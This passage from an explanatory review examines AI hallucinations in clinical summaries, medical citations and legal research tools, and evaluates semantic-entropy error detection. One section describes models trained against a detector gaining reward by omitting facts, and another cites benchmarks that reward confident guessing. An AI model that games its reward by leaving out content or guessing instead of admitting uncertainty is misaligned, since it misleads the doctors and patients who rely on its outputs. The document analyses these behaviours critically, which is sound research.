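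### What clinicians and researchers blamed

Kim and colleagues also surveyed people in medicine and research between September and December 2024. Insufficient training data was among the causes of hallucinations that respondents cited most often, with 31 mentions, and a lack of specialist knowledge was the most common limitation, with 30. Medical models are supposed to have both the data and the knowledge. These answers are opinions about the cause, and the benchmark results give reason to doubt that more medical text would solve the problem.

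Only 23 of the 75 participants were physicians, although the study calls this a survey of clinicians. Of the rest, 29 were medical researchers and 15 were data scientists or analysts. Seventy people completed the survey. The first version of the paper reports that 37 respondents had encountered hallucinations, but that number must be too low, because it also reports 38 mentions of hallucinations in literature reviews alone.

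Most respondents did not consider the consequences serious. Of the 59 who rated the impact, 31 chose low or none, 21 moderate, and 7 high or very high. Checking may have limited the damage, since 51 people said they compared the output with other sources. The survey can't show how often hallucinations occur, because it counted the people who reported them rather than the answers that contained them. It also covers many uses besides patient care, and people who had noticed hallucinations may have been more willing to take part.

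### Revising a summary without retraining

A hospital that can't retrain a model can still have it revise each summary before a doctor sees it. AgenticSum, the system that Piya and Beheshti built, does this in four stages:

1. **Filtering.** The software scores each sentence of the source and keeps a fixed share of them.
2. **Drafting.** The model summarizes the sentences that remain.
3. **Detection.** The software gives each sentence of the draft a score based on attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier word influences the next one. The score is the share of attention that went to the source, as opposed to the summary so far. A model also judges whether the source explicitly states what the sentence claims.
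4. **Repair.** The model rewrites any sentence that fails the second check or has a low attention score.

Detection and repair repeat until the average attention score settles, no new problems appear, or the rounds run out.

As the paper describes it, the filter can't separate important sentences from trivial ones. A sentence's score is the sum of all attention weights within it, divided by the number of attention heads (parallel sets of weights) and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words). The weights for each token in each head add up to 1, so every sentence gets a score of exactly 1. The actual software may calculate something else.

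The detector allows no inference, which helps it find errors but also causes false alarms. In one example, the source describes a patient who was well until "10 days ago, when he began" to have headaches, and the summary calls him "a 10-year-old male". The detector correctly flagged the age, but it also flagged the patient's sex as unspecified, despite the "he".

AgenticSum, which uses Llama 3.2 3B, did slightly better than that model alone. On hospital records, the hallucination score given by a model judge fell from 2.11 to 1.88, while completeness rose from 3.25 to 3.43. Coherence fell from 4.38 to 3.88, perhaps because the software revised the text sentence by sentence.

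Human raters saw a much larger improvement. Twenty-three people compared a draft with its revision for each of three cases, and between 78% and 91% of them, depending on the case, correctly identified the draft as the one with more hallucinations. Their average severity rating fell from about 3.9 out of 5 for the drafts to about 2.0 for the revisions. But the drafts all contained hallucinations, and three cases are too few to show how the system performs on other records. Fewer than half of the raters had medical degrees.

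It is also unclear which stage reduces hallucinations, because Piya and Beheshti did not count them when they tested the stages separately. They instead measured how closely the wording and meaning matched a reference summary. Filtering alone made several of these scores worse, and repair improved most of them.

Revision requires several rounds of checking and rewriting for every summary, while preference training requires that work only once, to make the preference pairs. But revision lets a hospital switch to a better model or detector without retraining.

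### Fewer errors by saying less

A model trained against a detector gets no reward for avoiding errors that the detector misses. It can also earn a higher reward by writing less. Suppose a summary has ten statements and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. Cutting it to five statements lowers the expected number of errors from 1 to 0.5 without making any statement more reliable. Basu and Huynh found the same concern about overly cautious answers in several of the studies they reviewed.

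Seethakantha and colleagues answer part of this objection well by having clinicians count the final errors. A model that had only learned to avoid detection by MedCAT would not have done well on that count. They also acknowledge that detectors can miss errors or flag correct text, and suggest combining several, though they tested their two only separately.

They protect less well against omissions. The revision prompt includes an instruction to add important missing facts, but the paper reports neither a completeness score nor the length of the summaries. The closest measure is relevance, which rose from 3.23 to 3.90 with preference training, evidence against a severe loss of content. But among the four versions that used revision or preference training, those with fewer hallucinations also scored lower on relevance, from 4.20 for the version with 31 hallucinations to 3.90 for the version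 with 15. These differences are small, but they are consistent with some of the gain in faithfulness coming from leaving out content.

Models can leave out important facts even when they have plenty of room. In *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts*, Das, Ahmed and Sakib (2025) asked open-weight models to summarize a discharge report in up to 1,000 characters. Gemma 2 used 505 characters and Llama used 617. Both left out the follow-up blood tests for the patient's liver and the plan for managing his high blood pressure. This is only one report, but a detector that looks for unsupported statements would not catch either omission.

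AgenticSum has the same weakness. In one of its examples, the first draft left out that a man with severe depression had planned to kill himself by carbon monoxide poisoning. The detector can't flag the missing plan, and the repair stage works from the filtered source, so it can't restore anything the filter removed. Piya and Beheshti acknowledge that the system does not address subtle omissions. Its higher completeness score is only limited evidence that its summaries are more complete, because the score came from a model judge, and model judges often miss omissions.

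A model can also produce a high share of supported statements while making little use of the record. Many patients with pneumonia receive antibiotics, so a model that always writes that they did will usually be right. Gonehal, Wen and Novey point out in *The Hallucination Dependence Index* that two models can both score 87% on supported claims and still differ in clinical safety. Their index measures how much a model's hallucination rate falls, proportionally, when it is given the evidence. If a model hallucinated in 40% of its statements without the record and 10% with it, the record would have removed three quarters of the hallucinations.

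Faithfulness and completeness need not conflict. Asgari and colleagues' prompt changes eliminated major omissions without adding hallucinations. For preference training, a simple precaution would be to list the important facts in each source and discard any pair whose revised summary contains fewer of them than the original summary. The model would then get no reward for dropping an important fact along with an error.

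## Cited sources that do not support the answer, in medicine and in law

An AI scribe works from a fixed source, the recorded consultation, but a chatbot or search tool that answers a general medical question has to find its own sources. Many tools list their sources beside the answer. The sources may not support the answer, and some may not exist, but the list still makes the answer look checked. Lawyers who use AI have the same problem with court rulings, and their mistakes are easier to study because judges describe them in published decisions.

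### Three ways a citation can fail

| Failure | Invented medical example | Real legal example |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist. | An answer cites an article that no journal ever published. | A brief cited *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a case that never happened. |
| The source exists but does not support the sentence. | An answer claims that a drug prevents strokes and cites a real trial of the drug for migraine. | A brief quoted a sentence from a real ruling that does not contain it. |
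| The source supports the sentence but is outdated or does not apply. | An answer about a child gives the adult dose from a real guideline. | A research tool presented a legal rule as valid and cited the ruling that had overturned it. |

Readers can usually detect a nonexistent source by searching for its title, but they have to read the source to find the second kind of failure and know the field to find the third. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, draws similar distinctions and points out that a displayed citation often shows only whether the source exists, and does not always show that reliably.

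A chatbot's claim can be correct even when its link is wrong. In *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbot answers about Peyronie's disease (a condition that bends the penis), two reviewers opened every cited source. Their categories included links that led to a different page from the one cited but where the information was correct, and real sources that did not contain the information. An automatic link checker would miss every error of the second kind.

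### What tests of medical citations have measured

Many tests have checked only whether a cited source exists and whether its details are right. *Confabulated references in the age of AI* (Fiorillo, 2026) cites earlier work in which 69% of the references ChatGPT gave in answer to medical questions were false. When a model writes a reference without a search function, it can give a plausible title and a real journal for a paper that does not exist.

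*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* tested a newer model, since replaced, on recommendations from American orthopaedic guidelines. Medical students compared each citation with its PubMed record and found that 49.34% were correct in every detail. The study describes this as an upper limit on reliability, because nobody checked whether the articles supported the recommendations. But a citation with a small typing error was marked wrong just like a citation to the wrong article. Readers can still find an article despite a typing error, so the share of citations that would lead them to a real article could be higher than 49.34%.

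Some chatbots give no sources unless the user asks. *Trust, truth and transparency* compared nine chatbots on surgical information and found that four, including ChatGPT-5 and two versions of DeepSeek, gave no references unless asked. All nine gave references when asked. A patient who doesn't think to ask may therefore get an answer without any sources to check.

SourceCheckup, a system for evaluating medical answers, tests whether the cited sources support the statements. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, SourceCheckup showed that valid links did not guarantee a fully supported answer, even when the model used retrieval.

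As with clinical notes, the error rate is higher for whole answers than for single statements. If the sources supported 90% of a tool's statements and errors were independent, only 43% of answers with eight statements would be fully supported. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 90% figure even though most of these answers would contain at least one unsupported statement.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) reduced hallucinations by 30% to 50% across the studies that Basu and Huynh reviewed. With that reduction, a tool that hallucinated in 20% of its answers would still do so in 10% to 14%. Basu and Huynh also found that RAG systems have trouble retrieving information on rare conditions, where doctors are especially likely to need help.

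### A test of legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have long dominated legal research in the United States. In 2023 and 2024, both added AI tools that retrieve documents from their databases and write answers with citations. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive credited retrieval with reducing hallucinations "to nearly zero".

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested those promises with 202 questions, which they registered publicly before the test so that they could not pick ones that made the tools look bad. The questions fell into four groups:

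- 80 were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation.
- 70 depended on the place or time, such as questions on which courts disagree or where the law had changed.
- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.
- 22 contained a false assumption. One asked about charging a pedestrian with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels.

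The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims. Citing an overruled case, or one from the wrong jurisdiction, also counted. An answer was incomplete if the tool refused to respond or gave correct information without a citation. A fourth person, grading only from the written rules, agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

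| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column is calculated from the others. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on the same share of questions, but Ask Practical Law AI mostly avoided errors by not giving a complete answer. Its complete answers were wrong nearly half the time. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which answered without retrieval.

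Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to contain mistakes. If the Lexis answers had been as long and kept the same error rate per word, about 31% of the complete ones would have included a hallucination. This is still well below Westlaw's 44%, so length explains only part of the difference.

The tools did better than expected on questions with false assumptions, where their accuracy was highest, but they did not always detect the false assumption. When asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI gave a citation that was "hallucination-free" in the sense that the case existed, but a different judge had decided it.

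### The vendors' replies

Thomson Reuters first objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product. The original version of the study covered Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only articles by the company's own lawyers, and LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) agreed that the comparison with LexisNexis was unfair. Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool, but it granted access after the first results came out, and the researchers added the tool to the study. The Westlaw tool was twice as accurate as Ask Practical Law AI but hallucinated nearly twice as often.

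Thomson Reuters then replied that in its own tests the tool was about 90% accurate on the kinds of questions its customers ask, with two lawyers grading each answer and a third settling disagreements. It suggested that the study included types of questions that customers rarely or never ask.

Both results could be right. Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions and did not present their rates as estimates for ordinary use. They were testing whether retrieval had solved the problem, as the vendors claimed. Even 90% accuracy would not solve it, since one answer in ten would still be inaccurate.

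LexisNexis also reported a much lower hallucination rate in its own data, according to Legal Dive. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, the company said it promised only that every linked citation was free of hallucination, not that answers would be perfect. A link means that the user can open the document. Magesh and colleagues point out that, under this definition, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would never hallucinate.

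In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024), the head of product management for Westlaw, prefers "errors" or "inaccuracies" to "hallucination", because people often take "hallucination" to mean only a fabrication. A buyer comparing tools should therefore ask which of the three failures a vendor's error rate includes.

The tested products date from spring 2024, and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon afterwards, so the rates are too old to describe what either company sells now. The kinds of errors the tools made are more likely to have persisted, because most current tools still retrieve documents and then write from them.

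### Where retrieval goes wrong

Suppose a doctor asks a medical search tool whether a patient with type 2 diabetes and an eGFR of 25 can take metformin, a common diabetes drug. (The eGFR is an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood.) Suppose also that a guideline, invented for this example, recommends metformin for most adults with type 2 diabetes in its introduction, but in a later section advises doctors to stop it if the eGFR is below 30. The correct answer is no, but the tool can make a mistake at several steps. The real examples below come from the legal test. Magesh and colleagues could see which documents each tool had retrieved but not which passages reached the model, so the cause of each error is partly a guess.

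The search may miss the guideline and return an article about metformin and weight loss instead. Lexis+ AI made a similar mistake when asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who misunderstood the facts. It relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated concept with a similar name. For a question about whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on dismissing bankruptcy and patent cases, although the underlying issue was negligence. Such a tool needs to identify the underlying issue before it searches, and to decline to answer if it finds nothing relevant.

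Even if the search finds the guideline, the model may get the wrong part of it. RAG systems usually cut documents into short passages, and the introduction may match the question better than the section on kidneys. The tool would then recommend metformin and cite a real, current guideline. Something similar may have happened when Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*. The court described the law in that ruling but then struck it down. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping each passage with its heading and surrounding text, or by retrieving more passages. VeriFact's verdicts, for example, improved as its judge received more facts.

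A model can also retrieve the right passage and fail to use it. Most of its training text about metformin probably recommended the drug, and that may outweigh one retrieved sentence about kidneys. In 2024, Ask Practical Law AI presented the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws as valid, two years after the Supreme Court had abandoned it. All three articles it cited discussed the change, and one had "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title, so better search would not have prevented the error. The model has to be trained to give priority to the retrieved text, or a separate check has to catch the cases where it does not.

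A model can also draw a conclusion that goes further than the passage it cites. For example, it could easily add that a patient needs insulin when the guideline only advises stopping metformin. Ask Practical Law AI correctly explained that courts may admit a dying person's statement as evidence in homicide cases, but then suggested that the rule could apply to "any case", when it covers only homicide prosecutions and civil cases. Westlaw's tool presented a defendant's announcement about digital property as the court's own position, though the court had only reported it. Checking each claim separately, as VeriFact does, could catch such errors. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* applies that approach to medical answers.

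Finally, the model may faithfully follow a document that is out of date. A medical tool needs the date of each guideline, the patients it covers, and whether a newer one has replaced it. Legal databases already hold much of the equivalent information about cases. Westlaw's KeyCite system puts a red flag on rulings that are no longer good law on at least one point. But Westlaw's AI tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the answer and left out the flagged ones. If so, readers got the outdated rule without the flag that would have warned them about it. A medical tool would have the same flaw if it removed retracted articles only from its list of references.

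The two main legal tools failed for different reasons. For each tool, the table gives the percentage of hallucinated answers with each cause, and the calculated percentage of all questions. One answer can have several causes.

| Cause | Lexis+ AI, hallucinated answers | Westlaw, hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI, all questions | Westlaw, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 8% | 7% |
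| Source that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 6% | 8% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 5% | 20% |
| Agreeing with a mistaken user | 6% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

Poor retrieval affected about the same share of questions for Westlaw and Lexis+ AI (last two columns), although Westlaw's retrieval looks much better in the first two columns. Reasoning errors were about four times as common in Westlaw's answers, so a stronger language model would probably have helped Westlaw more than a better search engine.

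### Fabricated citations in court

The first widely reported case in the US federal courts was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, in which a brief written with ChatGPT cited seven nonexistent cases, including *Varghese*. The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin has since kept a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions about AI-hallucinated material. The legal AI vendor Vaquill reported that the database had 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025, so it tripled in less than ten months.

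Many of the people responsible are not lawyers. About two in five of the US cases in Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* involve a lawyer, and most of the others presumably involve people who represented themselves. US decisions involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

The database can't show how often AI tools invent citations, because it includes only incidents that a court noticed and wrote about. Some of the growth may come from judges looking harder, and some from more people using AI. The Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn notes that Charlotin's total includes false quotations and misrepresented or outdated rulings as well as invented cases.

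In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a February 2026 ruling by the federal appeals court in New Orleans, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) observed that fabrications in legal filings now often take the form of false quotations from real cases, which are harder to recognize than fake cases. The brief had 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. The court fined the lawyer $2,500, partly because her explanations were evasive.

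Two months later, the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026) involved one of the specialized tools. John Farris had pleaded guilty in a Kentucky drug case and was appealing the longer sentence he received for playing a leading role. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had a staff member upload the court documents to CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' AI platform, which drafted the brief. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours and filed it.

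The file was still named "CoCounsel Skill Results", which made them suspicious. They looked up the citations and found that every source was real but three quotations were not. The brief also misrepresented two earlier rulings. It said the court in *United States v. Washington* had reversed a similar sentence increase, when the court had upheld it. It quoted *United States v. Anthony* as finding no evidence that the defendant supervised anyone, although that defendant had admitted to being a supervisor.

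Howe accepted full responsibility. He told the court that he was unfamiliar with the program and had not been disciplined in a 40-year career. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case, and referred him for possible disciplinary proceedings. It also sent its opinion to the Kentucky Bar Association. The error also harmed his client, Farris, who had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs.

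In 2023, the company that first developed CoCounsel advertised that the product "does not make up facts". The bad brief shows that a tool connected to a large database of real rulings can still produce quotations that appear in none of them, although a single case can't establish how often the current product fails. The judges cited the study by Magesh and colleagues when they warned lawyers that they must check the output even of tools from trusted legal companies.

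### Who checks the citation

Readers of a legal brief have reason to look for mistakes. The opposing side gains if it can show that a cited ruling does not exist or was about something else, and the judge has access to the same databases. Quotations are particularly easy to check because a reader can look for the exact words in the ruling. The lawyer who signed the brief is responsible for it, and the penalty can be far heavier than Howe's. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case over false citations and then ordered the attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them.

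An answer to a medical question usually has no such opponent. The doctor or patient who asked is often the only person who sees it, and *When fluency outpaces provenance* notes that users may lack the time, specialist knowledge or database access to check it. If nobody opens the source, the answer may not be tested until the patient is treated, and even then the result can be hard to interpret. If the patient with poor kidney function takes metformin and gets worse, the doctor may blame the kidney disease and never suspect the search tool.

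The legal system's advantage is smaller than it looks, however. Opponents and judges examine what lawyers file in court, though in the Farris case a careless file name also helped expose the brief. They don't examine the advice a lawyer gives a client in private, so an error in that advice may be discovered only after a contract fails or a deadline passes. Medicine also has some independent checks, such as a pharmacist who questions a dose, but the pharmacist sees the prescription and not the AI answer behind it.

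Courts have also focused on the first two kinds of failure. A 2026 change to one US state's court rules, quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), requires verification that the authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer could meet that requirement by accurately quoting an overruled case. In medicine, the third kind of failure may be the most important, because treatments change and a recommendation that is right for one patient can harm another. Basu and Huynh cite a warning that retrieval can reinforce patients' misconceptions even when the content is accurate.

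Medical research has reviewers who could check references before publication, but they do not always do so. Fiorillo warns that fabricated references are contaminating the biomedical literature as researchers use language models to draft papers. This also makes retrieval less reliable. A search tool could faithfully report a real, published article that cites, as evidence for its claim, a study that never took place. A reader would discover the problem only by looking up the article's own references, because the answer would match the article.

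## Semantic entropy: using a model's disagreement with itself to flag errors

Semantic entropy can flag possible errors in an AI answer using only the model, which helps because there is often no patient record or guideline at hand to check the answer against. Software asks the model the same question several times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. If they differ a lot, the answers are probably guesses. The method can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

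### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues trace such guesses to both main stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples, but birthdays don't, so the model has to have seen each one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Models may also get facts about rare diseases wrong because few texts mention them, though medical facts are less arbitrary than birthdays.

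Developers could use the second stage, which turns the raw model into a useful assistant, to teach it to answer "I don't know" instead of making these errors. But they want high scores on benchmarks, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. On those benchmarks, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, while "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

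Their remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1 that the question states openly. "I don't know" still scores zero. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right:

- Expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)
- This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t.

When t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. At 95% confidence, a model should answer because its expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5. At 70% confidence, it should abstain because its expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2.

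The rule can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions and gets 70 right, while another gets 65 right and 5 wrong and abstains on 30. Right-or-wrong grading puts the first model ahead, 70 points to 65. With the 9-point penalty, the first model scores −200 and the second scores 20.

Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and did not train models under both scoring rules, so their paper can't show how much hallucination would fall if benchmarks changed. They point out that retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model still scores better by guessing when its search finds nothing useful.

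### How the method works

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call errors like the three birthdays confabulations. These are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details, such as the random number the software uses to pick each word. In their medical example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers correctly (KRAS G12C) and sometimes incorrectly (KRAS G12D).

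The method has three steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers in their main tests.
2. A language model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together as answers to a question about the capital of France.
3. The software calculates the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread.

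The formula is:

SE = −Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of group i, and the sum runs over all the groups. In the full version, the software adds up the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in each group, then rescales the totals to sum to 1. A simpler version uses the share of answers in each group. It performed about as well, and it works with models whose developers don't reveal the probabilities.

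Suppose a doctor asks for the usual daily dose of a drug, and the ten answers fall into three groups.

| Dose | Answers | pᵢ | −pᵢ × ln(pᵢ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mg | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 25 mg | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 100 mg | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

If all ten answers were 50 mg, the entropy would be −1 × ln(1), or zero. If all ten were different, it would be ln(10), or 2.30.

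An entropy of 0.80 is a reason to look the dose up, but it doesn't show which dose is right. Even the most common answer can be wrong. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time instead of the correct answer, 1.

Unlike older measures, semantic entropy groups answers by meaning. A method that compared only the wording would count "50 mg once a day" and "one 50 mg tablet daily" as a disagreement. But grouping by meaning can also go wrong. In one of the original examples, some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the software put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer. The same false alarm could occur if some answers gave a dose with its frequency and others gave only the dose.

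Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, identify two weaknesses of such methods, unstable grouping and the noise from drawing only a few answers. Their version also rephrases the question, and it outperformed strong alternatives on two general question sets.

### The original results

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, all now outdated, on five sets of questions. The sets covered the life sciences (BioASQ), trivia, general knowledge, school mathematics and questions from Google searches. The models received no background text, partly because with it they would have made too few mistakes to study. Each model answered each question ten times, and then once more with little randomness. GPT-4 compared this additional answer with the reference answer, and the researchers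 measured how well the entropy of the other ten predicted whether it was wrong.

| Method | Average score (AUROC) |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true, with examples | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.687 |

The score is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is rated more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Semantic entropy scores 0.790, which means it ranks about one such pair in five in the wrong order. It is useful for deciding which answers to check first, but much too weak for approving answers without a check.

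The averages cover all 30 combinations of model and question set, so they don't show how the method did on biomedical questions in particular. One of the biomedical examples went well. Asked what the protein STARD10 does, Llama 2 described three unrelated functions in three attempts, and both kinds of entropy flagged the answer. (The reference answer is that it transports lipids.)

Semantic entropy is harder to apply to a clinical note, which makes many claims at once, because two versions of the same paragraph may differ only in the order of their facts. Farquhar and colleagues tested a way around this on 21 short biographies by GPT-4, which contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. A model split each biography into claims and wrote six questions that each claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times without seeing the claim, and the software averaged the entropy over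 the six questions. This flagged false claims better than two simpler methods that also relied on GPT-4's own answers. Checking a hospital summary with 30 claims this way would require 540 extra answers.

### Tests on medical images

*Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) applied the simpler version to models that answer questions about radiology images. The models answered each question 15 times. The researchers then discarded questions whose entropy exceeded a cutoff, set at either 0.6 or 0.3, and recalculated accuracy on the rest.

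They used base-10 logarithms, which make the numbers smaller. The dose example scores 0.35 on that scale, so the stricter cutoff would discard it and the looser one would keep it. (*HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, avoids confusion over the base by dividing the entropy by its highest possible value.)

Both cutoffs let through a good deal of disagreement. The table gives the entropy for some possible splits of 15 answers.

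| Split of the 15 answers | Entropy (base 10) | Kept at 0.3? | Kept at 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 9 and 6 | 0.29 | Yes | Yes |
| 11, 3 and 1 | 0.32 | No | Yes |
| 4, 4, 4 and 3 | 0.599 | No | Yes |

A question would therefore pass the stricter filter if the model named one disease nine times and another six times. At 0.6, it could pass even if the model named four diseases about equally often. A radiologist would be unlikely to call either set of answers consistent.

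Accuracy after filtering can also mislead, because it excludes the discarded questions. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a filter removes 25 of the wrong answers and 15 of the right ones. Accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, but a doctor using the model gets 45 right answers instead of 60.

*VIHD* (2026) describes a variant for medical images that collects a second set of answers after masking part of the image information. Answers to general questions, such as the type of scan, usually stay the same, while answers to questions about details are more likely to change. If the two sets of answers are similar, the software combines them to reinforce what they share. If they differ, it uses the contrast to suppress errors caused by the masking. The method needs twice as many answers as ordinary semantic entropy for the same number of attempts per image.

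### Errors the model repeats

Suppose a guideline lowered the recommended dose of a drug last year, but most of a model's training text gives the old dose. The model could give the old dose in ten answers out of ten, and the entropy would be zero, just as it would be for ten correct answers.

Farquhar and colleagues state that their method covers arbitrary errors, but not mistakes learned from bad training data or systematic failures of reasoning. Their tests nevertheless counted every wrong answer, so the score of 0.790 understates how well the method finds the errors it is designed for. But doctors need protection from all of these errors, so 0.790 is the relevant score for them.

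Masking part of an image doesn't necessarily help detect errors. A model that ignored the image and always named the most common disease would give the same answer with and without the masking, and the variant in *VIHD* would probably count that agreement as a sign that the answer is reliable.

Drug interactions show how large a systematic gap can be. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Bischof and colleagues on real patients' medication lists. The standard method, based on established drug databases, found 280 clinically relevant interactions, and GPT-4 found 80. For interactions that can dangerously disturb the heart's rhythm, the counts were 85 and 8. Asking GPT-4 specifically about these raised its count only to 19. Its answers varied when the researchers repeated a question, so semantic entropy might have flagged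 some of them, but it could not have detected an interaction that was missing from every answer, because there was no disagreement to measure.

The same is true if the error comes from the question or the record. If the record lists an allergy the patient doesn't have, the model can repeat it in every answer. Checking claims against a reliable outside source, much as VeriFact checks them against the patient's record, can catch some of the errors that repeated sampling misses.

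The share of errors that today's models repeat consistently is hard to know. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that arbitrary errors were a major category in 2024, because semantic entropy did better than a classifier that could in principle also detect other kinds. If developers have since trained models to guess less, consistent errors may make up a larger share of the remaining errors. Semantic entropy would then be less useful for newer models, even though they make fewer mistakes overall.

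### What repeated sampling costs

Ten answers cost about ten times as much as one. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists a price for both models of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If a question takes 500 tokens and each answer takes 2,000, including any reasoning, one answer costs 8.4 cents and ten cost 84 cents. Grouping the answers adds to the cost because it takes nine comparisons if all ten agree and 45 if they all differ, though a small model can make these comparisons.

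Eighty-four cents is little for a single difficult question about treatment, but a hospital system with 10,000 questions a day would pay $8,400 a day instead of $840. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) describes sampling methods as effective but computationally burdensome, and proposes a different kind of detector. Sampling also adds delay, because the ten answers can be generated in parallel but can't be grouped until they are finished. Artsi and colleagues report that reasoning can lengthen a response to between 5 and 10 seconds, which they consider too slow for high-volume tasks.

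Drawing fewer answers to save money makes the method less reliable, and ten is already a small number. If a model gives a different answer 10% of the time, ten answers will all agree in 35% of cases (0.9¹⁰). It takes 29 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing the different answer at least once. Ten matching answers are therefore weak evidence that the model would give the same answer more than 90% of the time, and even weaker evidence that the answer is right.

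### When a missed error costs more than a needless warning

The software also needs a threshold above which it warns the doctor or withholds the answer. Suppose a missed error does nine times as much harm as a needless warning. If an answer has a probability q of being wrong, the expected harm is 9q without a warning and 1 − q with one. A warning is therefore better when q is above 10%, or equivalently when confidence is below 90%. This is the same threshold as t = 0.9 in the scoring rule.

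Entropy isn't a probability of error, however. A hospital would have to try the system on questions with known answers and count the errors at each level of entropy. Suppose it does so with 1,000 answers:

- All the sampled answers agree for 620, of which 20 are wrong.
- They differ slightly for 240, of which 40 are wrong.
- They differ widely for 140, of which 40 are wrong.

The last three columns show the total cost if a missed error is as bad as one needless warning, nine of them, or 50.

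| Policy | Errors missed | Needless warnings | Cost at 1 | Cost at 9 | Cost at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warn | 100 | 0 | 100 | 900 | 5,000 |
| Warn if the answers differ widely | 60 | 100 | 160 | 640 | 3,100 |
| Warn if they differ at all | 20 | 300 | 320 | 480 | 1,300 |
| Always warn | 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

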